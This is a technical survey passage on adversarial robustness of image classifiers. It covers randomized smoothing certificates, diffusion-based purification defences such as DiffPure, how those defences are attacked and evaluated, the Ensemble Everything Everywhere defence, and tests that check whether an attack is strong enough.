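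Both results concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a method that used more information about a particular network might avoid them. Larger pictures of the same scene can also tolerate more noise, because averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-pixel-wide picture cuts the noise to a quarter and still leaves a recognisable 56-pixel-wide picture. In the best case this would cancel the loss, but ImageNet classifiers are far from tolerating that much noise.

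The ℓ2 guarantee does not shrink in the same way. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that also contains the factor 1/√d, multiplied by the typical length of the noise. That length grows with √d when σ is fixed, so for Gaussian noise the limit stays at about 5σ for images of any size.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

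Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, but certified only 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, improved on this by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing Gaussian noise, which is exactly what smoothing requires. At noise level t, the model expects a picture scaled by √αₜ with noise of variance 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is a known constant. The method works as follows:

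1. Choose the level t at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise to the picture, multiply the result by √αₜ, and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
3. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat with new noise and apply the theorem to the votes.

A diffusion model takes many small steps to generate a picture from scratch, but here a single step gave better results and needed much less computation. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the extra steps destroy information, so the denoiser's output becomes a guess at what was in the picture. For ImageNet, they combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and trained nothing new.

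The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets. The second row lists the best earlier result at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Best smoothing before diffusion models | 57% (68%) | 44.6% (57%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |
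| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60%) | 13.1% (60%) |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | – | 22.4% (41%) | – | – |

The diffusion model helps most at small radii, and at a radius of 3.0 it does worse than smoothing methods that use specially trained classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) continues this line of work.

LipNeXt uses a different kind of certificate, which involves no sampling and has no chance of failure. If changing the input by a distance of 1 can alter the top score's lead by at most K, called the Lipschitz constant, then a lead of m cannot disappear within a distance of m/K. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but it is usually very loose. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, make the limit much tighter. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson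 (2026) found a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training with little computation, and built networks with up to two billion weights. The previous best network of this kind had certified 14.2% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1.0. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the network became four times wider, with no sign of levelling off.

Smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, while diffusion-denoised smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier reached 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. The comparison is uneven because the smoothing classifier had been trained on millions of other photographs, while LipNeXt used extra synthetic images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also concludes that smoothing scales better than exact verification and gives higher certified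 accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 result for smoothing also implies a good ℓ∞ result at small budgets. A change of up to 2/255 per value has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43 on these small images, so the same classifier has a certified accuracy of at least 65.5% at 2/255. The best of a set of networks trained in 2019 with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval training, reached 47.5%. At 8/255, the length can reach 1.74, and smoothing's certified accuracy has already dropped to 35.5% at a length of 1.0. Adversarial training reaches a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, but without a guarantee.

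### Attacks that leave the theorem intact

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, so an attacker can make larger ones. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did so with changes that still look natural. Their Shadow Attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, but penalises large shifts in overall colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The result resembles soft light and shade. To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack raises the average score of a wrong class over hundreds of noisy copies, so that the wrong label wins by a wide margin and receives a certificate. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan "hook" and certified the answer.

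On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet with the same noise, attacked pictures had smaller certified radii than natural ones (0.38 against 0.61), although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes there. They also attacked larger CROWN-IBP networks trained for a budget of 8/255. On average, 32.7% of attacked pictures received a certified wrong label, while 28.8% of natural pictures received a certified right one.

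Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that pictures close to the attacked one get the same label, but the original picture is too far away to be covered. A valid certificate on a misclassified picture also proves that the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout a region around it, so the classifier's mistakes are not confined to thin pockets that a little noise would remove.

Rounding errors can make a certificate wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but these programs usually store numbers to about seven significant digits. A program may therefore report a radius slightly larger than the true one, or give the wrong label to a picture very close to a decision boundary. An attacker can search for such a picture just inside the reported radius. Rounding every bound in the safe direction fixes this, but makes the certified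 radius slightly smaller.

### Whether a certificate means security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate does not show that the label is correct. It measures only the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" could therefore certify all of them. In a published test, researchers know the correct labels and can discard certificates for wrong ones, but the owner of a deployed system does not know them and so cannot use a certificate to tell a clean picture from an attacked one.

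They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. A certificate in one norm may also offer little assurance against changes measured in another, or against rotations, and many certified radii are too small to cover all invisible changes. Above all, they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and warn of "security theater".

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the false confidence to do more harm. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people will behave.

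A certificate is the only result in this field that no later attack can overturn, provided that the proof and the program are correct. The results reported for defensive distillation were overturned after eight months, but the 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019 still stands, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

A certificate on an incoming picture can also be more useful than the main objection suggests. If an attacker can move a picture by at most 0.5 and the picture received has a certified radius above 0.5, the classifier must give the original the same label. That label may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. This argument fails if the attacker can exceed the limit, as the Shadow Attack does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether real attackers stay within a small, known limit, and outside a benchmark there is usually no reason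 to think they do.

### The price of provable stability

Ordinary classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. Diffusion-denoised smoothing certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at that radius without retraining the classifier, though accuracy on clean images fell from 88.6% to 82.8%. Recognising photographs therefore doesn't require vulnerability to changes of this size. However, the robustness comes from a vote over the classifier's predictions on thousands of noisy copies of each image, and the classifier itself is as vulnerable as before.

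Building the stability into a single network reduces clean accuracy more. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet for a radius of 0.14, its clean accuracy was 57.0% and it certified 41.2% of pictures at that radius. When they trained it for a radius of 1.0, its clean accuracy was only 41.0%. The loss is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the largest version, trained with synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of pictures at 0.14.

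Some of the accuracy is lost because the network is trained to be easy to check. Mao and colleagues found that training with interval bounds makes those bounds almost exact, while other training methods barely tighten them. A network can be robust without tight bounds, however, and methods that required less tightness achieved higher certified accuracy when an exact verifier checked the networks afterwards. The low ℓ∞ figures therefore reflect the limits of current proof methods as well as those of the networks, and they do not show how much accuracy a network must lose to be robust.

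## Diffusion purification, 2022–2026

Diffusion-denoised smoothing cleans thousands of noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues published the same year, uses a diffusion model to clean a single copy before an ordinary classifier sees it, and offers no certificate of robustness. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, when the best adversarially trained networks reached about 66%. Later evaluators have put the figure as low as 16.8%. Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker should be allowed to know about the defence's random noise.

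DiffPure handles a CIFAR-10 picture as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise in 100 small steps. Each step computes xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · εₜ, where εₜ is fresh noise and αₜ is a constant just below 1.
2. Take 100 steps back. In each one the diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little new noise.
3. Classify the result.

The added noise should mask the attacker's change, and the diffusion model, trained only on clean pictures, should then restore a clean one. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much erases the subject, so a cat may be restored as a dog. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had used the same idea with older generative models, but BPDA had broken PixelDefend and partly broken Defense-GAN.

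### Why DiffPure is hard to attack

To get a gradient for the pixels, an attacker has to work back from the classifier's loss through every denoising step, and each step runs a network with tens of layers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes why this is difficult. The chain is thousands of layers long, so the gradient may vanish or explode. Memory use grows with the number of steps, because computing a gradient normally means storing every intermediate result. The noise also changes the gradient from run to run. The usual BPDA shortcut, which treats the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged, works badly.

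Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but gives only approximate gradients. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) notes that these approximations can overstate robust accuracy.

Kang and colleagues' attack saves memory differently, by running the purifier once and storing only the picture after each step. It then works backwards, recomputing each step and discarding the calculations before moving to the next. They also added a loss that pushes each partly denoised picture away from the picture that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. This supplies a useful gradient at many points along the chain, not only at the end. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purifiers by over 20% compared with the best earlier attacks.

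### From 70.64% to 16.8%

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, collect four estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Evaluation | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT and full gradients | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | PGD with EOT and full gradients | 45.83% |
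| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | White-box attack with the randomness controlled | 16.8% |

Lee and Kim changed both the gradients and the attack, and the choice of attack considerably affects measured robustness. For the same purifier and classifier, Nguyen and colleagues list robust accuracy of 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AMRM-Pure* that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion defences, which they attribute to masked gradients.

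Li and colleagues obtained complete gradients by recomputing intermediate results, much as Kang and colleagues had, and their result was within about a percentage point of Lee and Kim's. That agreement makes a figure in the mid-forties fairly credible for an attacker who cannot predict the noise. The further drop to 16.8% came from a different assumption about the attacker.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) changed the limit on the attack instead. Their attack, DiffBreak, makes low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the picture. It limits them with a measure of how different two pictures look to people and sets no fixed maximum per colour value. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, ran DiffBreak on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, and robust accuracy was 0.0% on 64 pictures in each of three trials. That is a problem for anyone relying on the defence, but it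 doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, and it isn't comparable with the four figures above.

### Purified pictures lie further from the original

Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure leaves attacked images further from the clean originals than they were before purification. This counts against the natural explanation that any robustness it has comes from undoing the attack, and against Nie and colleagues' description of the purified images as matching the clean ones. Attacked CIFAR-10 images started at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. The added noise raised this to about 9, and denoising reduced it only to 3.64. The largest change to any colour value grew about tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.316, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

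Replacing the attack with random noise of the same size gave almost the same distances, so the movement has little to do with the attack. The purifier did bring pictures closer when they started much further away, for example from a distance of 16.1 to 9.3 after very heavy noise.

A subtler explanation is that purified images resemble natural ones as a group, even if each has moved away from its own original. Purification lowers their FID score, as this explanation predicts, but FID does not predict which purifier is more robust. Yuezhang and Wei compared DiffPure with a version that denoises without first adding noise, using 100 denoising steps in each. The denoise-only version had a worse FID (0.184 against 0.140) but higher robust accuracy (34.9% against 23.7%) when the attacker knew the random noise used in purification.

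### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

A computer generates "random" noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. With the seed fixed, DiffPure is an ordinary function that gives exactly one output for each picture.

Yuezhang and Wei compared how much the purifier's noise and its input each affect the output. They made small random changes to copies of a picture. The copies lay on average 1.00 from their centre before purification, 3.28 after purification with different noise each time, and 0.24 after purification with the same noise each time. Measured as variance, the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the input did.

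An attacker who prepares a change for one seed therefore faces a purifier that behaves quite differently under the next. The table shows the effect on robust accuracy. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA at 4/255 because PGD with full gradients would have taken too long.

| | Clean accuracy | Single random draw per step | EOT | Known seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
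| ImageNet | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

EOT dealt with random resizing in 2018 but was less effective against the randomness in DiffPure. Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT is really a transfer attack, because it finds a change that works against the average of many purifiers, and that change is then used against just one of them. Against DiffPure, the changes that EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for a given seed. The changes for two different seeds had a correlation of 0.08, so averaging helped only a little.

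Some of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% probably reflects a weak EOT attack. Yuezhang and Wei used 40 PGD steps and 15 random draws per step, while Nguyen and colleagues and Dou and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% on a similar defence. Computing power was the obstacle to a stronger attack, since the CIFAR-10 attacks took ten days on one GPU for only 1,000 test images. Even measured from 46.84%, knowing the seed makes a difference of more than 20 points.

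### Adversarial regions shaped like caps

Yuezhang and Wei propose a simple geometric explanation for why a poorly aligned attack fails. All changes of length ε form a sphere around the original image. Suppose one direction matters to the classifier, and its output flips once the image has moved a distance γ along it. A change then succeeds exactly when its component in that direction is greater than γ. The successful changes form a cap on the sphere, like the Arctic on a globe. An image may have several such caps.

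The model assumes that adversarial directions are rare and that the image crosses the decision boundary only once along each of them. This is consistent with the weakness of random noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise typically has only about 1.8% of its length along any given direction, so it almost never lands in the cap. A change whose cosine with the best attack is 0.17 moves the image 17% as far in the attack's direction as the attack itself would at the same length, which is enough only for images very close to the boundary.

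With a budget of ε and a boundary at distance γ, a cap can still contain up to (ε/γ)² mutually perpendicular directions. That is four if the boundary lies at half the budget and 100 if it lies at a tenth. This fits poorly with the early idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny, scattered pockets.

Yuezhang and Wei tested the model on a CIFAR-10 classifier with no purifier. For each of 1,000 pictures they did the following:

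1. Find an adversarial direction with PGD.
2. Draw 100 random directions.
3. Turn each random direction gradually towards the adversarial one, keeping the length of the change constant.
4. Record how accuracy over the 100 changes falls along the way.

If only the component along the adversarial direction matters, all 100 changes should enter the cap at nearly the same point, and accuracy should drop abruptly. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way. It dropped much more gradually for a small group of pictures that lay so close to the boundary that random changes already fooled the classifier some of the time.

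This is decent evidence for one classifier, but it does not cover adversarial regions that PGD fails to find. The drop was also not perfectly sharp, which Yuezhang and Wei attribute to a slightly curved boundary that real attacks exploit.

The evidence that caps explain the purifier's extra robustness is weaker. As the model predicts, attacks that were better aligned with the known-seed attack left less extra robustness. But every attack tested had a cosine below about 0.2 with the known-seed attack. The only other data point is the known-seed attack itself, which has a cosine of 1 and leaves no extra robustness by definition. Between these values, artificial mixtures of the best direction and random ones show a smooth decline in extra robustness, but nobody has shown that a practical attack on an unknown seed can reach that range.

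### Shrinking the attack

DiffPure keeps 23.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker knows the seed, while the undefended classifier falls to about zero. Yuezhang and Wei trace this remainder to the shrinking effect seen above, which they measure with a compression rate:

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

Here f is the purifier with its noise fixed and η is a small random change. A rate of 0.231 means that two slightly different pictures are 23.1% as far apart after purification as before. Both purified pictures may be far from the original, but they are close to each other, so the classifier tends to give them the same label.

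The table compares three purifiers. "Steps" refers to denoising steps. Each cell gives the compression rate, then robust accuracy with a known seed. DDIM is a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising.

| Purifier | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.552, 0.1% | 0.299, 8.6% | 0.231, 23.7% | 0.201, 35.3% |
| Denoising only | 0.461, 0.6% | 0.248, 18.5% | 0.195, 34.9% | 0.177, 43.0% |
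| DDIM | 0.641, 0.1% | 0.364, 2.2% | 0.281, 10.9% | 0.241, 15.6% |

The three purifiers fall on roughly the same curve. For example, DiffPure with 150 steps and the denoise-only version with 100 steps have nearly equal compression rates, and robust accuracies of 35.3% and 34.9%.

The curve comes from the classifier. At a rate of 0.231, the purifier shrinks an attack of 8/255 to roughly 1.8/255, and some pictures are far enough from the classifier's decision boundary to still be classified correctly. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a change to each purified picture the classifier alone could tolerate, and used this to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. They predicted 26.0% for DiffPure (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for denoising only (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). Two of the three predictions are too high, perhaps because the purifier shrinks random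 changes more than it shrinks an attacker's. The predictions are still close for a method that needs only random noise and the classifier's own limits.

So the purifier leaves the classifier's weakness as it was and delivers a smaller attack to it. The shrinking happens because each denoising step moves a picture towards more probable ones, and the pull is strongest in directions where natural pictures hardly vary. If the data follow a bell curve with variance σ² in some direction, a step of size h multiplies differences in that direction by

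1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.005, each step keeps 99.5% of a difference along a direction with variance 1, and half of a difference along one with variance 0.01. After ten steps, about 95% of the first difference and 0.1% of the second remain. Real images do not follow a bell curve, but Yuezhang and Wei found the same general pattern in diffusion models, which shrink changes that look unnatural and mostly preserve the kinds of change found in natural images. That may be how DiffBreak's smooth changes survive purification, though Yuezhang and Wei did not test that attack.

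Image codecs, the programs that compress picture files, make it possible to test purification without randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put learned codecs in front of ImageNet classifiers and varied how realistic the reconstructed pictures were. At 4/255, greater realism raised robust accuracy from 26.68% to 39.00% with one codec and from 16.30% to 34.50% with another. They conclude that gradient masking does not explain the gains, and that realistic invented detail helps to hide the attack. This seems at odds with the finding that FID does not predict robustness in diffusion models, though the two kinds of purifier are quite different. Räber and colleagues also used only ten PGD steps unless they stated otherwise, and attacks that short have failed to expose weak defences before.

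### Whether an attacker may know the seed

Yuezhang and Wei, and independently Liu and colleagues, argue that the attacker should know the random seed that sets the defence's noise during testing. Otherwise the attacker prepares for one sample of noise and faces another, and the attack may fail only because the noise changed. For most images, every seed still has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so by this reasoning the extra robustness seen with an unknown seed is gradient masking.

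The argument for assuming that the attacker does not know the random seed starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, which justifies white-box attacks but still allows the defender a secret key. Noise that the defender draws after the image arrives is much like such a key. The attacker then needs a single perturbation that works for most seeds. Even if every seed has its own adversarial example, there may be no such perturbation within the budget, in which case the protection is real. The guarantee of randomised smoothing also requires noise that is independent of the attacker's image.

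Nguyen and colleagues take this side in practice. They conjecture that more noise is important for "deceiving white-box attacks" and build their defence around it, though they state that the defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation.

Testing with a known seed better measures how purification changes the classifier's vulnerability, and it shows a modest gain in robustness. For a deployed system with secret noise, 23.7% is too pessimistic, but the figures from EOT are only upper limits, and Yuezhang and Wei expect attacks with many more random draws to lower them. Secret noise also protects less well when an attacker can try again. If a changed picture fools the purifier on 30% of draws, submitting it five times will fool the purifier at least once about 83% of the time.

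### Purifiers tested with full gradients

Lee and Kim followed their attack with an improved purifier that runs the diffusion model eight times, and reported 55.82% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design a new attack for it.

Three purifiers from 2026 have faced full-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All three use the same ordinary classifier design, WideResNet-28-10. The main tests averaged over each purifier's randomness instead of fixing the seed.

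| Purifier | Pictures tested | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 512 | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 512 | 62.13% | 75.83% |
| TARO | 128 | – | 71.09% |
| TARO with a model of the attacker's changes | 128 | – | 87.50% |

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the subject recognisable, it steers the early denoising steps towards a random point near the input image. The steering must stop before denoising ends, or the purifier rebuilds the adversarial perturbation along with the image and robust accuracy drops to nearly zero. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, but they measured it with AutoAttack, which was the weaker attack on CIFAR-10.

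AMRM-Pure hides patches of an image and adjusts the image until a model can fill them in well from the rest. Dou and colleagues report 75.83% accuracy for it under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for an adversarially trained network of the same size. However, they also describe AutoAttack as too lenient on diffusion defences. AMRM-Pure's 62.13% under PGD with EOT is a fairer figure to compare with the adversarially trained network's 63.35%, and the two are about equal.

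Purifiers that adjust the picture in this way can also mask gradients by accident. Each adjustment follows the gradient of some loss, so an attacker has to compute how that gradient changes with the picture. Common software skips this computation by default and treats the gradient as a constant, as if the purifier shifted every picture by the same amount. Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a 2025 purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 91.1%. With the missing term restored, robust accuracy fell to 0.0%.

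The purifier TARO adjusts a picture by combining the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. The two-level version had a robust accuracy of 88.27% under PGD with EOT, but that test used a one-step approximation of the gradient. AutoAttack with full gradients lowered it to 71.09%. A variant that also learns what attackers' changes look like kept 87.50%, which is 3.5 points below its clean accuracy and above the 73.71% record for adversarial training.

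That would be a remarkable result, but it was measured on 128 images using AutoAttack. PGD with EOT and full gradients gave figures 12 to 16 points lower than AutoAttack did for DiffPure, NADD and AMRM-Pure, and Wesego and Rooshenas do not report results for that attack on TARO.

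## Ensemble Everything Everywhere, 2024

Diffusion purifiers put a large generative model in front of the classifier. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs much less compute. It shows an ordinary network several noisy copies of a picture together and combines the label predictions from its inner layers. Without any adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record of 73.71%. On CIFAR-100 they reported about 48%, above the record of 42.67%. The changes made by successful attacks also tended to look like something a person could recognise, which many researchers took as a sign of real robustness. Three months later, another team reported that the defence had almost no robustness. That result came from a bug, but after fixing it the team still measured a robust accuracy of only 11.3%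 on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100.

### Noisy copies and a vote between layers

The defence classifies a CIFAR picture as follows:

1. Make copies of the 32-by-32 picture at resolutions of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarge them to the original size.
2. Add random noise to all four versions, shift each by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the four versions into one input with 12 values per pixel instead of three. Feed it to ResNet152, a standard network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on stacks like this one.
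4. Read a prediction from each of the network's layers, using a small linear classifier trained for that layer, and combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The copies imitate the eye's constant small movements, which keep it from seeing quite the same image twice. The vote between layers came from an experiment in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a network's final answer. The wrong class became probable only in the last few layers, and the earlier ones still recognised the original object. Attacks on early layers left the late ones mostly unaffected. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to fool many layers at once.

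CrossMax is meant to stop an attacker from winning the vote by fooling one layer very strongly. In the example below, the picture shows a cat, and an attack has pushed the late layer towards "dog". Each cell gives the scores for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle layer | 5, 2, −1 | 0, −3, −6 | 0, −3, −3 |
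| Late layer | 2, 14, 1 | −12, 0, −13 | −12, 0, −10 |
| Combined | Average: 3.7, 6, 0.3 | – | Median: 0, −2, −3 |

Step 1 subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that producing large numbers gives a layer no extra influence. Step 2 subtracts each class's highest score in any layer, so that a very high score from one layer does little to raise a class's result. The last step takes the median for each class. Averaging the logits would have given "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat". For real networks, which have many layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest score instead of the median.

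Some of this protection is real, because "dog" cannot win here while two of the three layers rank "cat" first. But the rule also hides information from a gradient attack. The median for "dog" comes from the early layer, so raising the late layer's dog score from 14 to 20, or the middle layer's from 2 to 2.5, doesn't change the combined result. If the middle layer's score passes 3, it becomes the median, and the early layer's dog score stops mattering. PGD therefore gets its direction from a few layers at a time, and which layers it uses can change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching as an advantage, because it keeps changing what the attacker has to target.

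### Why the defence looked credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for models that make random choices, with the usual budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked copies only | 89.17%, 41.44% | 65.70%, 25.00% |
| With a vote between layers | 87.14%, 53.12% | 65.71%, 46.29% |
| Three such models combined | 90.20%, 71.88% | 67.71%, 48.16% |
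| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.00%, 78.13% | 61.17%, 51.28% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 pictures, so the 71.88% is uncertain by about eight points either way. They also seem to come from reclassifying the attacked pictures with new random noise. AutoAttack's own figures for pictures still classified correctly were lower, at 68.75% for the three combined models and 43.75% for the single model listed at 53.12%.

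Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step of CrossMax, which picks out one layer's score per class, with a simple average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if the original step had been masking gradients. This is weak evidence against masking, because adversarial training had probably given the model some robustness that didn't depend on that step, and partial masking would also produce a drop of almost 19 points.

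The images produced by attacking the model were more persuasive. Taking 400 gradient steps from a photograph of a pear towards "apple" added an edge that divided the fruit into two apples. A cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky when the target was "dinosaur". These changes were as large as 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget, but the same attack on an ordinary network usually produces only noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They attributed adversarial examples to a mismatch between human and machine classification, an idea that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) later expressed in terms of dimension.

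### Perceptually aligned gradients

A model has perceptually aligned gradients if following the gradient towards a class makes a picture look more like that class to a person. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported this property in adversarially trained networks. These networks' gradients highlighted edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. PGD attacks on the adversarially trained networks, with a much larger perturbation budget than in training, turned pictures into plausible examples of another class.

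Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so whatever still affects its scores is more likely to be something people can see. They also took the pictures as evidence against gradient masking. If following the gradient eventually produces a convincing picture of another class, the gradient is evidently useful to an attack, so the model's robustness is less likely to come from misleading gradients.

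Other methods gave similar results. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture at each step. The attack produced recognisable features of the target class, although the network had not been trained on adversarial examples. Adding more noise made the pictures more coherent, as the attack tended to produce a single object instead of scattering parts of it across the picture.

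That leaves open whether aligned gradients make a model robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any attacked pictures. For each class t, they added a penalty

1 − cos(∇f_t(x), g(x, t)),

where f_t is the network's score for class t and g is a direction that should make the picture x look more like t. The best directions came from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 0% to 23.97%, compared with 37.59% for adversarial training on the same architecture. Clean accuracy fell from 93.61% to 78.56%. A heavier penalty produced both more recognisable attacks and more robustness.

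So the link between robustness and aligned gradients is real but loose. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still describes it as running in both directions. But Ganz and colleagues cite earlier work that found aligned gradients in networks adversarially trained with only a small perturbation budget, and such networks need not be robust at 8/255. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise includes a regime of "weak" robustness in its account of how aligned gradients arise.

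*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of an ordinary classifier's logits can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function h(x) to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays the same, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇h, which could be a picture of anything. The gradient of the loss, which most attacks follow, does not change. Gradients that look meaningful can therefore be evidence of robustness only when combined with facts about how the model came to have them.

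### Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) suspected that the defence was masking its gradients. Plots of the loss around test images and a test of the attack itself both suggested this.

The test comes from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. To find out whether an attack is too weak, Zimmermann and colleagues change the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists:

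1. Take a test picture and create random variations of it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Keep all the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner variations from those at the edge.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Every variation at the edge is now an adversarial example for the original picture.
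4. Run the attack on this modified model and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the budget.
5. Repeat for many pictures, and compare the attack's success rate with that of random guessing.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds at least 95% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. Its code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the model's behaviour during the attack. Once that was fixed and the number of PGD steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time on the modified model and cut the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

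Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. One of the two flawed evaluations that passed used a sound attack but aimed it away from the model's prediction rather than away from the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified model makes no mistakes before the attack.

The attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere succeeded in only 60% of tests where adversarial examples were certain to exist, so its failure on other images was weak evidence that the defence worked.

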